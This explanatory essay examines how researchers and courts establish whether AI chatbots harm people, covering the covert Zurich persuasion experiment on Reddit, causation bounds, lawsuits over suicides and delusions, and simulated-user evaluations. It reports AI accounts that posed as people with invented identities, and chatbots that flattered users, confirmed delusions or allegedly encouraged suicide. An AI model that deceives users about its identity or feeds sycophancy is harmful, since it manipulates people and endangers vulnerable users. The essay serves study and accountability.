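The inference can also fail in the other direction, because fraudsters ignore the ethical limits that researchers must respect. Researchers could at least test whether the effect shrinks as the stakes rise from £1 to £10 to £50. If it fell steeply, a serious harm of the same kind would be less likely, but researchers would still be guessing about sums that people can't afford to lose.

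### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The experiment on r/ChangeMyView avoided the artificial setting of a laboratory by not asking participants for consent. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation went to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024. One of the studies would use AI agents in online forums. In advice that was not legally binding, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and said the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full.

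*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes what the researchers did next and summarises their results. On the forum, anyone who posts an opinion can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers randomly assigned new posts to one of three types of AI reply. The generic version used only the post itself. The personalised version also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model that the researchers had trained on earlier replies that had won deltas.

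For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge chose one in a knockout tournament. An account that appeared to belong to a person then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it contained nothing harmful or unethical. But reading a comment can't show how a false claim to have survived rape will affect a real survivor.

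The AI commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed the 478 that had not been deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent, and replies from the specially trained model 9 percent. Human replies won one 3 percent of the time.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers assigned posts at random only among the three AI versions, with no control group of posts that received no AI reply. They chose posts that the models could answer without recent knowledge, while human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, although even if none of those had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been about 7 percent. A delta shows only that someone publicly acknowledged a good argument, not that they still held the new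 view a week later. The best-supported result is that personalisation made no detectable difference, because random assignment makes that comparison fair.

Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to publish an archive of 1,532 of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that the accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or being an immigrant, in 43 percent of these comments and appealed to personal experience in about 65 percent. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account wrote "as a Black man" to criticise the Black Lives Matter movement and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

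The researchers also told the model profiling the posters that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though none had done so. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes these instructions.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. In a statement published in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments and apologised. They argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

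The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and rejected the idea that the risk was low. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, worried that it could damage the forum, because people may stop debating there if they suspect they are arguing with bots. A moderator said the moderators were happy to help researchers who asked first, but that these researchers had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out calling the study low-risk, although she admits she might not have foreseen it if she had sat on the committee.

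The university's ethics commission initially defended the work, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. But it also formally warned the lead researcher. According to Swissinfo, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. The researchers, however, stated in their summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

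Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologized more fully, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before the studies began.

Even the claim that the bots had gone unnoticed is doubtful. The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments, but a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

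In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert and two colleagues call the Zurich study unethical but support field experiments that researchers conduct openly. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to invite members to a trial in which some replies might come from an AI. The moderators might have refused, and volunteers might have been more suspicious than usual, but only people who had agreed to the possibility would have received AI replies.

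### Testing without adding a new danger

Researchers can sometimes limit an experiment to things people would have encountered anyway. When a company plans to give all its users a new feature, such as a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, it can choose at random who gets it first. The others are the control group until they get it too. A service with tens of millions of users could easily find 235,000 people for each group, and those with the feature would be using it in their ordinary lives.

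This kind of *staged release* can only measure harms that appear before everyone has the feature. If the delay is three months, an effect that takes a year will appear after both groups have the feature, so comparing them won't reveal it. The company would also need surveys or medical records, with permission, because its own logs don't show who has stopped taking their tablets. The design is easiest to defend ethically when nobody has a strong reason to expect harm. If the company already suspects the feature is dangerous, its plan to release it anyway doesn't justify giving it to the first group.

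When a feature suspected of causing harm is already in use, researchers can remove it for some people instead of adding it for others. For example, they could give a random half of a group of volunteers a version of their usual chatbot that flatters them less. If the suspicion is right, that half should end up better off, so an ethics board could more easily let vulnerable people take part. Researchers could then study severe harms by counting how many the change prevents, although detecting a fall from 2 to 1 in 10,000 takes as many people as detecting a rise from 1 to 2.

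Removing a feature doesn't necessarily undo what it has already done, so finding no improvement wouldn't prove that the feature was harmless. People who are attached to a companion may also find the change distressing. The other half of the volunteers keep using something that the researchers think may be hurting them. An AI trial could handle this the way medical trials handle a similar problem, by having an independent committee watch the results as they come in and stop the trial once the evidence is clear.

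Companies can also test different versions of a model on their live users without asking for volunteers. These tests use the current model, include a huge number of people behaving naturally, and produce results within weeks, before the next version replaces the one tested. Companies can therefore detect small or rare effects better than any outside researcher can.

The ethical problem is that users may not know they are in an experiment. In 2014, Facebook drew criticism from academics, lawyers and politicians for secretly changing thousands of people's news feeds to see how positive and negative posts affected their mood. Swissinfo reports that the company defended the test's purpose but later admitted going about it the wrong way. A company also decides what to measure and whether to publish the results. If it counts only how often users return, a chatbot that makes people dependent on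 it will look like an improvement. Users could instead choose whether to join such tests, and an outside board could approve the measures in advance and require the company to publish the results, even embarrassing ones.

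## Can anyone show that an AI harmed one particular person?

Suppose 30 percent of the people who use a chatbot in a large randomised experiment come to hold a certain false belief, compared with 20 percent of the control group. The chatbot clearly caused some of its users to form the belief. A user who holds it may want to know whether she is one of them, or to prove in court that she is. As in the tablets experiment, she can't learn this from the results or use them to prove it, because nobody was in both groups.

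If the chatbot never talks anyone out of the belief, then 20 of the 30 believers in every 100 users would have held it anyway, and the chatbot caused it in the other 10. If the chatbot does talk some people out of the belief, it caused it in more than 10. The table shows two groups of 100 people that would produce the same results.

| Type of person | Chatbot never prevents the belief | Chatbot often prevents it |
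|---|---|---|
| Holds the belief with or without the chatbot | 20 | 0 |
| Holds it only with the chatbot | 10 | 30 |
| Holds it only without the chatbot | 0 | 20 |
| Never holds it | 70 | 50 |

In both groups, 30 people hold the belief if everyone uses the chatbot and 20 hold it if nobody does. But if the chatbot never prevents the belief, it caused the belief in 10 of the 30 believers, and if it often prevents the belief, it may have caused it in all 30. A larger experiment could not distinguish the two groups, because both would still give the same percentages.

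### How far an experiment narrows the answer

The computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much such an experiment can show. Write *p*₁ for the share of people who hold the belief with the chatbot and *p*₀ for the share who hold it without. The share of users in whom the chatbot caused the belief then lies between these limits:

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share caused ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

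In the example, between 10 and 30 percent of people hold the belief because of the chatbot. This share can't be lower than the gap between the two groups, or the gap would be smaller. It also can't be higher than the share who hold the belief with the chatbot, or than the share who would not hold it without the chatbot.

For a user who holds the belief, Tian and Pearl call the probability that she would not have held it without the chatbot the *probability of necessity*. Dividing both limits by *p*₁ gives its range, here from 0.10/0.30 to 0.30/0.30, or from one third to one. If the chatbot never prevents the belief, the probability is exactly the lower limit:

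1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ = 1 − 0.20/0.30 = 1/3

These limits are *sharp*, meaning that no analysis of the same data could tighten them. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for outcomes with more than two values, such as a belief rated from 0 to 10.

The assumption that an exposure never protects anyone is reasonable for many poisons, but much less so for a chatbot, which might pass on a rumour to one person and correct it for another.

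In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives equivalent limits for companies that test a new version of a product on their users, but counts good outcomes instead of bad ones. If *g*₁ is the share who stay free of the false belief with the chatbot and *g*₀ is the share who do so without it, the share harmed lies between max(0, *g*₀ − *g*₁) and min(*g*₀, 1 − *g*₁). If *g*₁ is 70 percent and *g*₀ is 80 percent, the share harmed is again between 10 and 30 percent.

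His formula also shows that a change can harm many people even when its average effect is zero. If half of users have a good outcome with each version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have helped half of them and harmed the other half.

Knowing more about the users can narrow the range. Suppose the chatbot gives arguments for and against the claim, and half of the participants have never heard of the claim before. In this half, 40 percent believe the claim after using the chatbot, compared with 10 percent without the chatbot. The other half have heard only their friends' arguments for the claim, and the chatbot gives them their first objections. In this half, 20 percent believe the claim after using the chatbot, compared with 30 percent without the chatbot.

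The overall figures are still 30 and 20 percent. But the chatbot must have caused the belief in at least 30 percent of the newcomers, or 15 percent of everyone, so the range for the whole group narrows to between 15 and 30 percent. For a newcomer who holds the belief, the probability that the chatbot caused it is at least 75 percent (0.30/0.40). For a believer whose friends had already argued for the claim, the experiment is consistent with any probability from 0 to 100 percent. Kallus uses subgroups in this way, and *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) does the same for Tian and Pearl's limits.

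Kallus proves that an exact answer is possible only in special cases, such as when the chatbot invented the claim. If nobody in the control group could have come across the claim, *p*₀ is zero, and everyone who believes it got it from the chatbot.

### Does the risk have to double?

Courts usually distinguish *general causation*, whether a product can cause a certain type of injury, from *specific causation*, whether it caused this person's injury. In an ordinary civil case, the person suing has to show that both are more likely than not. A good experiment is strong evidence of general causation for the outcome it measured. But no ethical experiment could test whether chatbots cause suicide, so in suicide cases even general causation has to be shown with indirect evidence.

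Tian and Pearl note that courts deciding specific causation have often asked whether the product at least doubled the risk. The rule follows from the formula, because 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁ is above one half whenever *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀. If an injury affects 2 in 1,000 people without a product and 5 in 1,000 with it, the product caused at least 3 of every 5 injuries among its users. The believer in the first example would fail this test, because the chatbot raised the risk only from 20 to 30 percent.

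She may still have a good case, because the formula gives only the lowest probability that fits the data. A doubled risk is enough to pass 50 percent but isn't necessary, which is why Tian and Pearl describe the doubled-risk rule as conservative. If the chatbot talked 6 people in every 100 out of the belief, it must have caused the belief in 16, which is more than half of the 30 believers. Her case gets stronger the more people the chatbot talked out of the belief.

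Counting cases can also miss harm that comes early. Suppose a chatbot makes every user who would have adopted a false belief within a year adopt it six months sooner. At the end of the year, the belief is equally common among users and non-users, although the chatbot misled each believer for an extra six months.

Another criticism is that the rule is all or nothing. Assume that the product never protects anyone. If it raises a risk by half, it caused a third of its users' injuries, but no injured user wins on this evidence. If it multiplies the risk by 2.1, every injured user wins, including the 48 percent who would have been injured anyway. Paying each person in proportion to the probability that the product caused their injury would avoid these extremes, but a company would then owe money to people it never harmed. A defender of the threshold can say that a court should not make anyone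 pay for an injury they probably didn't cause.

Another difficulty is that the person may be unlike the average participant in a study. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug, in which an experiment found that 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not receive it. On these figures alone, the probability that the drug caused a given user's death could be as low as 12.5 percent.

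The court also has records of 2,000 patients who made their own choice. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 28 died. The experiment implies that if none of the 2,000 had taken it, 28 would have died. The deaths among non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100 percent.

Researchers could combine experiments and records in the same way for chatbots, since people choose how much to use them. But the method needs very precise figures from the same population. If the death rate without the drug were 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, the experiment would imply 30 deaths among the 2,000, the same as the actual number. The probability could then be anything from zero to 100 percent.

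### The suits against Character.AI

In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed court records and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The main ruling he found came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son.

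In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than ideas expressed in it.

Her distinction affects which counterfactual matters. If the alleged defect is a missing age check, the question is whether the boy would have lived if the app had checked his age. A check that he could easily have got round might not have saved him, even if he would have lived without the conversations.

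No jury will answer that question in Garcia's case, because the parties settled. Her suit and three other families' suits against the company ended in October 2026, and the terms of her settlement are not on the court's docket. A settlement does not establish what caused a death. The company filed for bankruptcy the same month, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also reports.

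### Transcripts in the suits against OpenAI

Many of the suits against OpenAI are still in progress in California. A February 2026 order grouped some of them as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in that order. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' mental decline.

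By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers had told the judge in July to expect at least 50. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

Both sides in the dispute over Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, use his chat transcripts. His family's lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of coaching him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that a full reading of the chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before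 he first used it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

A court can use the full transcripts to check whether the model gave the replies that the family describes, how often it recommended help, and whether it did so when the danger was greatest. But the model's other replies could have harmed him even if it recommended help a hundred times, and proof that a reply was harmful wouldn't establish that he would have lived without it.

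The earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence for both sides. They make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. If he described them in the chats, they also support an argument that ChatGPT's replies should have taken that danger into account. The family doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, because California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. But conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

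Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, believes that chats with ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), he says that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Mathias had also written about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting.

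If ChatGPT introduced these words, the painting is good evidence that ChatGPT's ideas reached him. It is weaker evidence about why he died, since a teenager already in despair might look for a philosophy that seemed to explain his despair. The transcripts should at least show who used the words first.

A single set of conversations can also raise several questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. His own estate filed a separate federal suit over his suicide. ChatGPT could have contributed to both deaths, to one or to neither. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge declined to defer to the state case because of "substantial doubt" that it would resolve every issue in the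 federal one.

A plaintiff who proves causation can still lose. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

### The eight states' suits

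On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent.

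According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. As of 25 October, Moen had found no ruling on the states' claims.

The states' main charge partly avoids the problem of specific causation. A court could find that a company misled the public about safety without deciding what caused any one death. The individual cases would still matter as evidence that the danger was real and that the company had reason to know about it.

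### Case reports and simulated delusions

In several of these suits, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made a delusion worse. One plaintiff with bipolar disorder says that he told the chatbot about his delusions and that it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Doctors sometimes publish a *case report*, a detailed account of one patient's illness and treatment. A careful report can establish that a patient had a delusion, when it began, whether its content matched the patient's chats with a chatbot, and what happened after treatment. It can also alert other doctors to a possible danger. But it can't show how common the problem is, and it rarely shows that the chatbot caused the delusion.

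Many people would have a psychotic episode soon after using a chatbot by coincidence alone. If 100 million people use a chatbot every week and 1 in 10,000 of them has a psychotic episode in a given year, 10,000 users will have one that year within a week of using it, even if chatbots are harmless. The illness may also cause heavy chatbot use, since someone in a manic episode may sleep very little and type all night. A delusion about a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it either. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, so the delusion may only reflect what the patient was doing when the illness began.

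Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot talking with a perfectly rational user, so they could change how sycophantic the chatbot was and keep everything else the same. A doctor can't do that with a patient's past. If the mechanism that misled the simulated user also works in people, good mental health and sound reasoning would not rule out the chatbot as a cause of harm.

The model therefore makes general causation more plausible, but it can't show how often such spirals happen to real people, or that one happened to a particular plaintiff. It represents a delusion as extreme confidence in an outlandish belief, but psychosis can also involve hallucinations and confused thinking.

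### Evidence about the individual

Someone trying to prove specific causation can start from the group figures and add evidence about the person. Take the user whose belief had a one in three chance (odds of 1 to 2) of coming from the chatbot, assuming that the chatbot never prevents the belief. She explains her belief with an unusual false statistic that also appears in her chats. If believers give such an explanation six times as often when the chatbot caused their belief as when it didn't, the odds become 6 to 2, or a 75 percent chance. But nobody is likely to have measured that factor of six, and each side's expert would probably propose a different number.

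Timing is better at ruling out a cause than at proving one. If she posted the claim online a month before she first opened the chatbot, she must have got it somewhere else, although the chatbot may have made her more certain. If the belief appeared the day after a chat, that is some evidence that the chatbot caused it, but people often ask a chatbot about something because they have just heard it from a friend. Dated messages and search records are more reliable than memory for establishing which came first.

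A person's history helps to show what would have happened anyway. A patient who had already stopped taking his blood pressure tablets on two occasions when he read the chatbot's one-sided answer has a weaker case than one who hadn't missed a dose in ten years. But a history of illness doesn't exclude harm, because a chatbot can make an existing illness worse. In that case, the comparison should be with the usual course of the illness, not with perfect health. The law generally doesn't excuse a defendant just because the victim was unusually vulnerable.

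People's own explanations are most useful if they are detailed and were given at the time, before anyone thought of suing. Later accounts may reflect grief, hindsight or a lawyer's questions. The lack of an explanation proves little, because the experiments on product recommendations and writing assistants showed that people often don't notice what influences them.

Stopping use of the chatbot can also provide evidence. Doctors who suspect a drug is causing a side effect may stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away. Their suspicion grows if the symptom comes back when the patient starts again. Similarly, a delusion that faded whenever someone stopped talking to a chatbot and returned whenever they resumed would be hard to dismiss as coincidence.

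In practice, people often stop using a chatbot because they have gone into hospital, where sleep, medication and seeing their families could also explain any improvement. A false belief can also persist long after its cause has gone, so a lack of improvement doesn't rule out the chatbot as the cause. Doctors can't ethically ask a patient to go back to a chatbot that they think caused a psychosis, so they can only learn from patients who return to it on their own. In a wrongful-death case, the test is possible only if the person had stopped and restarted, and left some record of how they felt each time.

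## Can software that reads or simulates conversations replace human participants?

An experiment on people can take months, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions of a model before releasing one. Developers therefore often replace measurements on people with *stand-in measures*, which are scores from a text classifier, an AI judge or a simulated user. These cost little and produce results within hours, but a better score doesn't necessarily mean less harm.

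### Labels on text

The simplest substitutes for human participants label what a model writes. DarkBench, a standard set of test prompts, tests for manipulative design such as flattery or tactics that keep users coming back. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses to persuade people unethically and whether outside pressure changes its behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that counting manipulative techniques could serve as a test before release if the count closely predicted the model's influence on people, but in their experiments it did not do so consistently.

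Developers can also label real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe".

One scale measured *reality distortion potential*, or whether a conversation could lead the user to distorted beliefs about reality. A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) were severe. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe ones.

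In one group of severe cases, Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that people were spying on the user, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude more often endorsed what the user already suspected, and seldom invented the false belief. The user then built on the endorsement.

The researchers measured potential rather than confirmed harm because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. They also saw each conversation on its own. If a user followed Claude's advice, regretted it and never came back, the transcript would not show the regret.

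They did search for signs that a distortion had affected a user, such as the user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations. They consider this a probable lower bound. But it could also overstate the harm that Claude caused, because many of these users already had their suspicions before the conversation and might have acted on them anyway.

Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or only users' willingness to confide had changed.

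The judge's accuracy is hard to assess from the published check, in which more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. With four levels, a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Small errors can also greatly distort the measured rate when the harm is rare. If the judge wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

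### Exposure times effect

Counting labels also gives a text that changes many minds the same weight as one that changes none. A study of Facebook posts about Covid vaccines shows how much this can matter. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 items, far more than they could have tested on people one by one. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines endanger health.

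They then combined each item's effect with its audience:

total impact = number of people who saw it × average effect on each person

Suppose a million people see a false story that lowers the share of its readers who intend to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points, so it dissuades about 20,000 people. An accurate but misleading story lowers the share by only half a point, a quarter as much, but 100 million people see it, so it dissuades 500,000 and does 25 times as much damage.

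Misleading stories that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive than flagged falsehoods, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). The researchers estimated that the unflagged stories had 46 times the impact of the flagged falsehoods (Knowledge at Wharton). An example of an unflagged story is a factual report that a healthy young person died after a vaccination, which readers may take as evidence that the vaccine caused the death. A moderator who removed only false statements would have left most of the estimated damage in place.

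The estimate covers people's intentions to get vaccinated, not whether they did. It also assumes that a post affects someone scrolling through Facebook much as it affects a participant who has agreed to read it.

An AI company could do the same calculation for its chatbot, since it can count how often each type of reply occurs. Suppose mild flattery appears in 7.6 percent of conversations and is 100 times as common as severe reality distortion. Flattery would then do more total harm if each case did more than a hundredth as much harm as a case of severe distortion. But the company would still need experiments on people to measure those harms. It would also have to decide whether making 100 users slightly overconfident is as bad as giving one user a serious delusion.

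### Can a model play the user?

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in a conversation. If simulated users responded as people do, researchers could estimate effects in an afternoon and study harms too serious to cause in people on purpose. The evidence so far is mixed and varies with what researchers want to predict.

Models are poor at predicting which arguments will change a particular person's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had given one reply a delta, which marks a reply that changed their view, and had not given one to the other. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

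The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had earned a delta, so random guesses would match the posters' decisions 50 percent of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched them 58.9 percent of the time. That gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.178, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The worst model, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.079, or about 54 percent agreement.

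The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had not earned a delta, while GLM-4.7 rejected more than 60 percent of those that had earned one. People responded better to replies that brought in something new, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging several of them would not remove the errors they share.

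In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people. These people had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. The models generally changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the others' views.

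In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), six models simulated 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments. The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. But when the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no systematic bias in either direction. Simulations may work better when they start from real survey answers than from answers the model generates.

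### Matching people's answers but not their reactions

A simulated user can sound realistic and still react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compares the user's next message with what a simulated user wrote at the same point. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed the chatbot's reply or insisted on their own position.

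| Who wrote the next message | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real users pushed back more when the chatbot disagreed with them, but GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the chatbot disagreed or not. The Claude models pushed back far too often, but the difference between their responses to being challenged and to being endorsed was about as large as it was for real users, or somewhat larger. Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

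When GPT-6 Luna simulated users, it reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user, who was supposed to believe it, corrected it. In a sycophancy test, this simulated user would push back mainly when the chatbot was wrong, so the test would provide little evidence of whether the chatbot gives in to users who are confidently mistaken.

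Part of the 12-percentage-point gap between Luna and real users depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often replied that the chatbot had misunderstood the request, and about half of these messages were a way of insisting. Counting those as pushback would shrink the gap to between 5 and 8 points. The labels also came from an AI judge. Still, showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs without making it more sensitive to disagreement.

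Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had three models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 interventions meant to change climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted people's answers almost as accurately as two ordinary statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating how much the interventions changed those answers were about twice as large.

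The researchers then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people in the control group, as someone without experimental results might do. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In one case, the error for climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

The simulated people were also too consistent. The correlation between belief in climate change and climate action was only 0.11 among real participants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o mini. In persuasion experiments, beliefs often change more than behaviour, and a simulation like this one could easily miss the difference. All three models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do better, but Huang found the same kind of problem in newer models.

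Surveys of simulated people can't settle whether simulated experiments work. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that based simulated people on two-hour interviews with 1,052 individuals. The simulated people's survey answers matched the participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but a simulation can reproduce people's opinions and still be wrong about what would change them.

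### The best evidence for simulation

Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, and models predict average effects much better than individual responses. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and compared its answers across the groups in each experiment. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't fully explain its accuracy.

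*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85. But a correlation can be high even if every estimate is too large. The economist Steve Bickley, who was not involved in the study, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. A developer could use such a model to choose which of ten chatbots to test first, but not to decide whether any chatbot's effect is small enough to ignore.

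The correlations were also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The experiments mostly tested short texts on average Americans, not weeks of conversation with people at risk.

Newer models give better estimates of effect size. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast results from researchers' published plans, without simulating participants. On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported result. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082 SD. Some of the remaining error came from imprecision in the experimental results.

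This is accurate enough to recognise a large effect, but the typical error is bigger than the 0.034 SD effect of Kalla's eight weeks of covert persuasion. Most of the economic programmes in the sample did some good, and both harmful results and forecasts of harm were relatively rare, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model would detect harm from something expected to help people.

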